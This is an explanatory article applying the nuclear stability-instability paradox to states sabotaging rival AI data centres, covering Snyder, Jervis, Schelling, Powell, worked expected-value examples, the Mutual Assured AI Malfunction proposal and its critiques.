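# The stability-instability paradox and sabotage between nuclear-armed AI rivals

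## Nuclear deterrence, sabotage and AI data centres: the basic terms

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that stable nuclear deterrence between two states makes conflict below the nuclear level more likely. Nuclear strategists developed it during the Cold War. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because large AI projects give a rival something valuable to attack without nuclear weapons, and because a 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on threats of sabotage to deter states from seeking AI dominance.

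Suppose that one nuclear-armed state's intelligence service reports that another is a few months from a decisive advance in AI. The advance might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. The rival is training the system at a few large data centres, which are visible in satellite pictures. The first state's leaders do not want a nuclear war, but they could use sub-nuclear means, which include everything short of nuclear weapons. Hackers could slow the work, agents could damage equipment, or missiles could hit a building. Sabotage means deliberately damaging or slowing a rival's project, whether covertly or openly. A limited strike is an open military attack on only a few chosen targets. The leaders have to judge how the rival would respond, and whether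 the fear of nuclear war would restrain the rival, themselves, or both.

### Second-strike capability and mutual nuclear deterrence

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee this. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958), made this argument when public debate mostly assumed the opposite. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would first have to reach their targets. Even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the lip of the crater, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it was about one in a million.

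Surviving an attack is only one of six requirements Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force must also run steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. Someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. The attacker can study all six in advance and exploit whichever the force is least able to meet.

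Vulnerable nuclear forces give both sides a reason to strike first. For example, if two hostile states each keep a hundred bombers on ten known airfields, ten bombs delivered without warning could destroy either force. A state that attacks first escapes retaliation but may lose everything if it waits, so in a crisis each has a reason to attack and knows that the other does too. If both states instead keep the same number of weapons on submarines that nobody can find, waiting is safe and attacking first gains nothing, because the other side will still retaliate.

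American officials worried about this problem at airfields even when the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union. In 1951 it had 428 and the Soviet Union had 25, according to Michael Gerson's history of the idea, a chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Yet NSC-68, an influential policy paper of the period, warned that once the Soviet Union had enough bombs for a disarming surprise attack, the existence of two large arsenals might act as "an incitement to war".

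The remedy was to make the forces harder to destroy. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls that the United States kept some bombers in the air, gave up missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and relied on submarines and on missiles in hardened silos. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets protecting their forces too. When some senators asked why he did not prefer an enemy open to attack, he replied that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed themselves vulnerable to an American first strike.

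That exchange explains why the definition of mutual nuclear deterrence requires both sides to have a second-strike capability and both to know it. A hidden force that the enemy believes it can destroy does not deter. Schelling also mentions that some analysts feared "too much stability" might shield a Soviet attack on Western Europe from an American nuclear response, a worry close to the stability-instability paradox.

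Advanced AI could unsettle the balance in another way. A state that relies on hidden submarines and on warning of an incoming attack has reason to fear that a rival's AI might find the submarines or defeat the warning. In the personal essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale sets out both possibilities.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, whether chosen or unintended. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adds that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, for example, NATO planners used cruise missiles against a Bosnian Serb air-defence target for purely practical reasons. This was the first use of cruise missiles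 in the conflict, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw it as a major escalation.

In deliberate escalation, a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, to gain an advantage, avoid losing or send a warning. A standard example is Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Germany hoped to cripple the British war economy, but instead brought the United States into the war much sooner than it had expected. An opponent can try to deter such a step by threatening punishment or by ensuring it would achieve little.

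Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state's deliberate act escalates a conflict in a way the state did not foresee. When United Nations forces advanced through North Korea in late 1950, Washington failed to see that China was likely to intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, and did not realise that the Americans had missed the signal. *Dangerous Thresholds* also describes a nuclear version, which the political scientist Barry Posen set out in the 1980s. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet radars and missile submarines as part of ordinary operations. Soviet leaders might then have concluded that they were losing their ability to retaliate, and used nuclear weapons while they still could. Threats do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the state that escalates does not know that it is doing so. To avoid it, that state needs to better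 understand the other side's thresholds.

Accidental escalation comes from events that nobody in charge intended, such as a bomber hitting the wrong target after a navigation error or a unit straying across a border. Training, clear rules of engagement and firm command make it less likely but cannot rule it out.

Sabotage of an AI project could go wrong in several ways. A government whose hackers had failed might decide to bomb the site. It might disable a data centre that it thought was commercial, then discover that its rival considered the site part of its defences. Malicious software might spread to a power grid that the attackers never meant to touch. Even people inside a government find it hard to predict which acts would lead it to escalate. *Dangerous Thresholds* makes the same point about attacks on satellites. American analysts could not say with certainty how their own government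 would react, and its leaders might not know until an attack happened.

Analysts differ on how worried to be about events running out of control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that inadvertent wars are rare, since few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorization. CNAS uses "inadvertent" more strictly than RAND does. China's leaders authorized their entry into the Korean War, but an American misjudgement was still enough to turn a war that the UN forces were winning into two more years of attrition. The rarity of unauthorized wars is therefore only partly reassuring, because a saboteur may also face a deliberate reply to an act whose importance it had underestimated.

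### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an assault the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, says that a preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, and a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War, is the usual example of preemption. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility is a standard case of prevention, since no Iraqi nuclear attack was imminent.

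The attack in the opening scene would be preventive, because the rival is building a system but has given no sign that it is about to attack anyone. A preemptive attack would require, for instance, good evidence that the rival was about to attack with a finished system.

*Striking First* bases the decision on two factors, the advantage of attacking now over being attacked later and the certainty that the enemy will attack if left alone. Leaders who expect the first superintelligence to confer lasting dominance would consider that advantage very large. They would find it much harder to establish how certain the threat is. Better spying might correct a mistake about how close the rival's project is to completion, but they would also be guessing at what the finished system could do and how the rival would use it, which the rival's own leaders may not know. By the RAND study's logic, leaders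 should give the advantage less weight when the threat is less certain. The study counts cases with a large advantage and an uncertain threat among the most difficult that leaders face.

International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence, but usually not preventive ones. Some legal scholars have proposed an exception for a state that is about to lose its last chance to forestall a threat, as Israel arguably was before the Osirak raid, but the proposal had not won wide acceptance when RAND published its study. A government that bombed a data centre on the eve of a breakthrough would probably make the same argument. It would also have to deal with the target's response. After the Osirak raid, Iraq made its weapons programmes much less vulnerable to attack.

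### Covert and open action

In covert action the attacker hides its role, while in open action it accepts that others will know who was responsible. A missile strike on a data centre would be difficult to disguise, but damaged equipment or corrupted software might look like an ordinary fault, leaving the victim unsure whether anyone had attacked. Even if the victim were sure, it would face the problem of attribution, which means working out who carried out the attack and convincing others.

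*Striking First* notes that many of the consequences that discourage preventive attacks apply far less to smaller operations, especially covert ones. Secrecy can also make restraint easier for the victim, because its leaders face less pressure to retaliate for an attack the public has not heard about. But an unacknowledged attack is a poor way to deliver a threat, because it may slow a project without making clear to the rival what it must do to avoid the next attack. If the victim traces the operation to the attacker, secrecy may also work against the attacker, because the victim will wonder what else is hidden in its systems.

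### What AI infrastructure is, and where it stands

AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, power supply, software and staff needed to train and run advanced AI. The data centres are the most exposed part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and run specialized AI hardware. The buildings are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. A large site has halls that hold the chips, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and extensive cooling equipment, and some sites have their own power plants.

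Few organizations can afford the largest sites. Training a leading model requires a very large number of chips to exchange data constantly. This is easiest when the chips are close together, which concentrates the cost and electricity demand in one place. In November 2025, 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

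A large site is also hard to move. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, started its first group of chips about eight months after land clearing began, which was fast. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, needed about 20 months to get the first AI building running at its campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Both sites depend on heavy equipment that stays in place, some of it outside the main site, such as the gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi that power Colossus 2.

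Cooling equipment makes data centres visible from above. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the power of the Horinger buildings for Epoch AI by measuring the cooling units in commercial satellite images. They identified which buildings were running from water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured smears where fans had moved during the exposure. One zone of the campus had nearly identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips.

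The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that satellites cannot see the chips inside data centres, but argues that the images are good enough to follow construction and roughly estimate capacity. Smaller data centres, which may occupy ordinary buildings in cities, are much harder to identify. Images of a building's exterior also don't show what the chips are doing. One site may run many jobs at once for different users, rather than a single training run (Epoch AI, 2026).

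The two sites also give a sense of the gap in AI computing capacity between the United States and China. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026), last updated in August and November. Capacity is in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | Colossus 2, Tennessee | Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia |
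|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | about 1,112,000 | about 81,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Chips | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Projected capacity | 1,824,000 in early 2027 | 141,000 in early 2028 |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, the largest AI data centre in the world. It uses about 18% as much power, so each megawatt provides less than half as much computing. Cottier and Bye's estimate of Horinger's capacity is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity. They also found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

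Single sites don't show how countries compare overall, but chip sales suggest a gap in the same direction. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they total about 690,000 H100-equivalents, well short of Colossus 2 alone. That total excludes Huawei's older chips and foreign chips owned by Chinese companies.

SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, so damage there would set back several companies at once. Their existing models could survive, because a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are files that a company can copy and store elsewhere. The people who know how to train the next model can also work far from the chips.

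## The theory: why a stable nuclear balance might invite smaller attacks

The stability-instability paradox grew out of Cold War fears for Western Europe, which relied on American nuclear threats for its defence.

### Snyder's argument and Jervis's restatement

In the early Cold War, NATO assumed that Soviet conventional forces in Europe outmatched its own. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a strategy of Massive Retaliation, which threatened to answer aggression, including a conventional invasion, with a nuclear attack on the Soviet homeland. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, and Western governments feared that Moscow would stop believing it.

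The American political scientist Glenn Snyder discussed the problem in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", by which he meant the conventional and nuclear balances respectively. He wrote that if neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, they would be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war", and about using nuclear weapons in a limited way, than if the nuclear balance were unstable. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, calls the essay the most widely cited source for the stability-instability paradox, although Snyder did not use that name in it. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart had stated the idea clearly in 1956, according to Kroenig and Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2015).

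The argument has five steps:

1. Each side has a second-strike capability, and both know it.
2. Starting a nuclear war would therefore be suicidal, so neither side will deliberately start one over anything less than its own survival.
3. A threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons is then hard to believe.
4. Only the cost of fighting and the chance of losing still deter a conventional attack.
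5. A state that had held back because it feared a nuclear reply is now free to attack.

The fifth step compares the stable nuclear balance with an earlier, less stable one. Kurita points out that, by Snyder's reasoning, conventional rivalry returns to roughly what it would be if neither side had nuclear weapons. That is more dangerous than before only if a nuclear threat had been suppressing attacks, as NATO believed it had during the US nuclear monopoly. The five steps give no reason to expect more attacks than there would be between two states without nuclear weapons.

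Snyder was also writing about armies and limited nuclear strikes. He excluded interference in the politics of poorer countries from his argument, treating it as a separate category. Applying his reasoning to sabotage therefore extends it, but the extension is natural because sabotage is even further from nuclear war than an invasion is.

Snyder himself recognized an opposing argument. If a stable nuclear balance makes gradual escalation easier, a potential attacker has more reason to fear it and may avoid starting even a limited war. He thought the original argument was probably stronger but needed heavy qualification, because states seemed to fear gradual escalation to all-out war almost as much as a sudden all-out attack.

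In a 1984 book, the American political scientist Robert Jervis restated the paradox as a matter of degree, writing that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he described the common view that nuclear weapons can at best prevent nuclear war and "may even facilitate" smaller conflicts. Some observers took this view of Soviet interventions in Africa, which they thought Moscow was carrying out under the protection of a nuclear stalemate. Jervis was more impressed by how cautiously the superpowers had treated each other.

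### Two mechanisms under one name

Writers use the name "stability-instability paradox" for two different explanations, which depend on nearly opposite beliefs about the risk of nuclear war.

In the low-risk mechanism, which Snyder described, nuclear war is so unlikely that smaller attacks are safe. This favours the side with stronger conventional forces. In the shield mechanism, nuclear war is likely enough that the victim of a small attack does not dare to retaliate with its full strength. This favours a weaker state that wants to change the status quo. S. Paul Kapur, an American political scientist, explained Pakistan's attacks on India this way.

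Kroenig and Trager built a mathematical model of the low-risk mechanism. Two states each decide whether to start a conventional war. If either does, both decide at the same moment whether to launch a nuclear strike. If even one side's nuclear weapons are vulnerable enough, both sides have a reason to strike first once fighting begins. Any conventional war would therefore become nuclear, so neither state starts one. If both forces can survive a first strike, neither state has to rush to launch, and a state that is unhappy enough with the status quo can fight a conventional war without expecting a nuclear one.

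In this model nuclear war happens only if someone chooses it. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that the result can reverse if nuclear war instead breaks out by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse. An unstable nuclear balance may then cause more conventional conflict, because the stronger state hesitates to press its advantage and the weaker state finds fighting more attractive. They expect this to be the exception. But this exception is close to the shield mechanism, which Kurita argues fits most of today's nuclear rivalries better because the state seeking change is usually the weaker one.

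A weaker state still has to make its nuclear threat believable. Snyder thought such threats would lose their force because using the weapons would bring devastating retaliation. Kurita argues that a state facing total defeat in a conventional war might rationally use them anyway. Its weakness makes the threat more credible because it would face such a defeat sooner than a strong state would.

The same reasoning limits what the weaker state can get away with. Its opponent may fear marching on its capital but still answer a border raid with another raid. Kurita therefore expects the weaker state to choose methods that differ in kind from conventional war, such as paramilitaries or proxy fighters. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who cannot negotiate openly can only settle on limits that both recognize. "No regular troops" is such a limit, and is much easier to hold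 than "only a few regular troops." Covert sabotage would stay within the first limit, but an open missile strike would not.

The two mechanisms lead to different behaviour. If nuclear war is very unlikely, the victim is as free to fight as the attacker was, so attacks should bring conventional retaliation and sometimes a sizeable conventional war. The attacker would prefer that neither side think about nuclear weapons. If the attacker is instead relying on its nuclear weapons to deter retaliation, it will remind the victim of them by issuing nuclear warnings, moving nuclear units or lowering its stated threshold for using them. The victim's response should then be weaker than its conventional strength would allow.

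The war in Ukraine shows how easy it is to confuse the two mechanisms. *Has the Forgotten “Stability-Instability Paradox” Belatedly Reared Its Ugly Head in Ukraine?* (2023) invokes the paradox, but its evidence is that Russian nuclear threats appeared to work: Western governments ruled out direct intervention and, at that point, had declined to send Ukraine combat aircraft and longer-range missiles. They held back because they took the risk of nuclear war seriously, which is the shield mechanism.

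The protection that nuclear weapons give an attacker may also weaken over time, because a victim of repeated attacks has good reason to look for ways of hitting back that stay below the nuclear threshold. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threatening a limited conventional operation can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if the operation would succeed militarily and keep the risk of escalation tolerable. In Kurita's account, the weaker state may respond by acquiring small nuclear weapons for battlefield use, to show that even a limited conventional attack could turn nuclear. Although each side is trying to deter the other, their combined actions make nuclear use more likely.

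### Schelling's and Powell's objection

The low-risk mechanism assumes that fear of nuclear war puts an upper limit, or escalation ceiling, on how far a conflict will go. Schelling's work gives reasons to doubt that such a ceiling could ever be firm.

Schelling wanted to explain how a state could gain anything from a nuclear threat that would be suicidal to carry out. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) explains that a state cannot credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war on purpose. But it can credibly start or continue a crisis or limited war that might get out of hand, because in a crisis "the participants are not fully in control of events". Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Both sides face the same danger, and each hopes the other will back down first.

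On this view, a small conflict can grow into a large one even when the nuclear balance is stable. Neither government wants nuclear war, but a false warning, a misread map or a commander acting alone could make it more likely. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error. "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," he said. Jervis uses the episode to argue that such dangers make leaders cautious, and that a state cannot safely use a local military advantage where its opponent has deep interests.

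That caution depends on leaders recognizing the danger. Jervis cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that states challenging deterrence almost always believed they could calculate and control the risks. Leaders who believe escalation has a limit can therefore be tempted to attack even if no such limit exists.

Powell makes Schelling's idea more precise by defining a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept to prevail. A state has more resolve when it values winning more or would lose more by giving in, and less when the possible catastrophe is worse. If both sides know which of them has more resolve, the less resolute side never starts a crisis, because it knows it would eventually have to back down. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. A secure nuclear force is therefore not enough to make a challenge attractive, because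 the attacker also needs some reason to believe the victim cares less about the outcome.

A later model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk: using more military force improves a state's chances in the fight but also makes nuclear war more likely. A more stable nuclear balance weakens this trade-off, which should lead to more large conventional clashes and fewer small ones. Powell presents this result as a formal version of the paradox, but it is hard to reconcile with using the paradox to predict more sabotage, because sabotage is a low-level form of conflict.

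Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models how nuclear risk can either help or hurt a defender. The defender builds up conventional forces, a challenger decides whether to try to seize something, and the defender decides whether to fight. Any war might accidentally turn nuclear. That risk makes war worse for the challenger, which helps deterrence, but it also makes war worse for the defender, who may give in. When both sides value the prize highly, a higher nuclear risk generally lets the defender manage with fewer conventional forces. When both value it only a little, the defender generally needs more forces, because otherwise it would no longer be willing to fight. The shield mechanism should therefore work best over smaller stakes. Schram leaves out disputes over national survival, so the model offers little evidence about prizes that either side considers existential.

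The length of a war matters too. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, Schram's formula for the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*w*(1 − *w*)))

Here *n* measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents, and *α* measures how quickly conventional fighting tends to reach a result. With invented values of *n* = 0.1 and *α* = 1, an evenly matched war (*w* = 0.5) has a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the risk falls to 0.9%, because one-sided wars end sooner and leave less time for something to go wrong. A state that worries about escalation may therefore hit harder to finish quickly. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully. By the same reasoning, one decisive operation might look safer to a saboteur than a long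 campaign, even if the single operation does more damage.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of escalation would have to fall before nuclear weapons made sabotage more attractive. For a state that weighs only expected gains and losses, sabotage pays if

*sG* > *C* + *pL*

where *s* is the chance that it succeeds, *G* is the gain from success, *C* is the direct cost, including any retaliation short of major war, *p* is the chance that it leads to major war, and *L* is the loss from that war. All the numbers below are invented.

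Let *s* = 0.5, *G* = 100 and *C* = 20, so the expected gain from sabotage is 50. Suppose that between two rivals without nuclear weapons, *p* is 5% and a major war would mean a loss of 500. The expected loss from war is then 25. Adding *C* brings the total expected loss to 45, so sabotage has a net expected gain of 5.

If both rivals now have nuclear weapons and the loss from major war rises to 10,000, a 5% chance of war means an expected loss of 500, far more than the sabotage would gain. For sabotage to be more tempting than it was between the non-nuclear rivals, *pL* must be below 25, so *p* must be below 0.25%. The loss from war is twenty times larger, so the chance of war must be less than a twentieth of what it was. Between 0.25% and 0.3%, sabotage is still worthwhile, but less so than without nuclear weapons. Above 0.3%, it is not worthwhile. That 0.3% is roughly the saboteur's resolve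 in Powell's sense, the greatest risk worth running for this prize.

The comparison changes if we start from an unstable nuclear balance, as Snyder did. The loss from war is then 10,000 both before and after stability increases, so any fall in *p* makes sabotage more tempting. If greater stability cuts the risk of war from 5% to 1%, the expected loss from war drops from 500 to 100. Snyder's claim would be true in this case, but a sensible state still would not attack, because its total expected loss of 120 would exceed its expected gain of 50.

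A bigger prize does not change the 0.25% threshold. If *G* were 1,000, sabotage between the nuclear rivals would be worthwhile at any risk below 4.8%, but non-nuclear rivals would also have more reason to attack. A government might therefore sabotage a nuclear-armed rival simply because the prize was enormous. The paradox applies only if the nuclear balance itself made the attack more attractive.

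The shield mechanism also lowers *C*. Suppose the attacker loses 5 from the operation itself and another 30 if the victim retaliates. If the victim retaliates half the time, the expected loss from retaliation is 15, which brings *C* to the original 20. If the victim never retaliated, *C* would be only 5, and the threshold for *p* would rise from 0.25% to 0.4%. Even if *C* were zero, the threshold would be only 0.45%, so a low *C* cannot make up for a 5% chance of nuclear war.

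But a victim that holds back also makes major war less likely, because much of the danger comes from the retaliation and counterattacks that follow the first attack. If we assume for simplicity that all of the danger comes from them, *p* is the chance that the victim retaliates multiplied by the chance that retaliation leads to major war. The table compares four invented cases.

| Case | Chance of retaliation | Chance that retaliation leads to major war | *p* | *C* | *pL* | Net gain from sabotage |
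|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 50% | 10% | 5% | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons, same behaviour | 50% | 10% | 5% | 20 | 500 | −470 |
| Low-risk mechanism | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Shield mechanism | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 5.3 | 20 | 24.7 |

The last two cases have the same overall risk of major war, but the saboteur gains more when the victim is too frightened to retaliate. Misjudging the chance of retaliation is also more dangerous in that case. If the real chance is 10% rather than 1%, the risk of major war rises to 2% and the net result falls to −158. In the low-risk case, the net result would fall only to −25 even if the victim were certain to retaliate.

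No government can measure the difference between a 0.2% and a 0.5% risk of escalation. Leaders who feel sure that a conflict will stay limited may treat the risk as zero, which makes almost any useful act of sabotage look worthwhile. Those who share Schelling's view would suspect that the risk is higher than any estimate they could justify. The decision to sabotage a rival may depend more on how leaders view this risk than on the nuclear balance.

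### What would count as evidence for each mechanism

Either mechanism could make small attacks more frequent, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by counting disputes. It helps to know who attacked, how the victim responded and what both governments privately thought about nuclear war.

If the low-risk mechanism is right, attacks should be more common after both sides gain a second-strike capability than when one side could still have disarmed the other, and victims should retaliate about as strongly as their conventional forces allow. The most persuasive evidence would be records of leaders approving an operation because they thought nuclear war was practically impossible. The mechanism would look weaker if leaders cancelled small operations for fear of escalation, or if attacks became rarer as nuclear forces became more secure. The Warsaw Pact's failure to invade Western Europe counts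 only somewhat against it, because historians still disagree about whether Moscow ever wanted to invade.

The best evidence for the shield mechanism would be a victim that had the means and the desire to hit back hard, but whose leaders chose not to because they feared nuclear war. Evidence that the attacker predicted this restraint, or made nuclear threats to bring it about, would strengthen the case. Strong conventional retaliation despite such threats would count against the mechanism. So would a long record of similar attacks from before the attacker had nuclear weapons. Critics raise this point about Pakistan, which supported low-intensity fighting against India long before it had the bomb.

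A victim's public silence after an attack is, on its own, weak evidence that nuclear fear restrained it. Some attacks are too minor to be worth answering, and Kurita notes that states could carry those out with or without nuclear weapons. After covert sabotage, the victim may also be unsure who was responsible, or may already have retaliated in secret.

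## Applying the theory to attacks on a rival's AI projects

Snyder's argument carries over to a government that wants to stop a rival's AI project only if five things are true:

1. Both sides' nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, and both governments know it.
2. The victim will not answer sabotage with nuclear weapons.
3. The attacker can bear any lesser retaliation.
4. Sabotage delays the project for long enough to be useful.
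5. The attacker can tell when the project has become dangerous enough to attack.

The Cold War theory already included the premises about nuclear forces and retaliation. The premises about delay and timing are new, and analysts have debated them since early 2025, mostly in response to the MAIM proposal.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe MAIM as a situation in which rivals respond with preventive sabotage to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for mutual nuclear deterrence. They expect nuclear deterrence to continue alongside MAIM, so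 the conditions for the stability-instability paradox would still exist.

Their argument starts with a rival's fears. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger other countries as well as itself. Either outcome would threaten the rival's survival, so the rival would rather disable the project than wait. A government that understands this will not try to race ahead, because it expects the attempt to fail.

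The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder that begins with espionage, to find out what the other side is doing, and moves up through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. At the top are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives another reason to climb slowly: the attacker doesn't know whether the milder methods will work until it has tried them.

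*Superintelligence Strategy* uses an "intelligence recursion" as its main example of a project worth attacking. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems do AI research without human help, and each generation designs the next. The paper argues that this is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly predicts that states will behave like this and partly advises them on how to make the arrangement less dangerous. The advice includes agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and not fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. The advice about fortification is unusual because governments that followed it would leave valuable assets open to attack. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the main criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our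 Best Option*.

### Safe sabotage and believable threats

MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent dangerous projects, so that states seldom have to act on it. The stability-instability paradox suggests that states will sabotage each other's projects often if they think it is safe. But MAIM also needs sabotage to be fairly safe, because a rival may conclude that the threat is a bluff if carrying it out could easily lead to a major war.

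In the worked example, a threat of sabotage is believable if the state making it would gain from carrying it out, which means *sG* > *C* + *pL*. But the state would then also gain from attacking without making a threat. For MAIM to prevent dangerous projects without constant attacks, the condition must hold when the rival starts a forbidden project and not otherwise.

Suppose that stopping a forbidden project is worth 1,000 to the attacker and stopping an ordinary one is worth 30. As before, sabotage has a 50% chance of success and direct costs of 20. Sabotaging the ordinary project then has an expected loss of 5 even with no risk of war, while sabotaging the forbidden one is worthwhile if the risk of war is below 4.8%. The rival therefore has good reason to believe a threat to sabotage forbidden projects, and can avoid an attack by keeping to ordinary ones. This threat works only if the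 attacker can tell the projects apart. The example also assumes that the attacker has little to gain from slowing ordinary AI work, which is doubtful between two countries competing for economic and military advantage.

The escalation ladder eases this tension without removing it. A rival will readily believe a threat of covert sabotage, but covert sabotage may be too weak to stop a determined government. Missile strikes would do more damage, but a threat to launch them is harder to believe. If the paradox applies to AI, most attacks should be near the bottom of the ladder. MIRI reports that players in two tabletop exercises often behaved this way. The United States and China covertly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

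Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide to accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war, and never sabotage American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to make the opposite point. They conclude that an ambiguous threat can deter, because no rival has taken down the US power grid even though nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear strike.

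That is a reasonable defence of ambiguity, but it weakens the premise that sabotage is safe. A nuclear response to damage at one data centre is hard to imagine, because the attacker could strike back with nuclear weapons of its own. An attack on the data centre's electricity supply might black out a whole region, and the attacker could not be sure how Washington would treat it.

Lesser retaliation is much more likely. The victim could sabotage the attacker's own AI projects, which would hurt a leading AI power far more than a state with little AI to lose. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete. To retaliate against an attacker with little AI, the victim would have to hit something else, perhaps the attacker's power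 grid or armed forces, and the conflict would spread beyond AI.

Retaliation also requires attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects sabotage has reason to hold back its project even if it doesn't know who the saboteur would be. They also say that a rival can learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line. The rival is less likely to learn this from anonymous sabotage, since it may not know who objects or to what.

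### Whether states could carry out the threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, was one of the earliest critiques of MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later restated their objection that MAIM isn't credible, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

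Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more exposed. Leading models require billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company would rather use to compete.

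The two sides have different tasks in mind. Disrupting one training run at a known site is plausible, and a state might do it without firing a missile. Disabling a country's whole AI industry is far harder. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's count held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, so destroying all of them would still leave about 85% intact. An open attack on sites across the United States would also be very hard to present as a limited strike.

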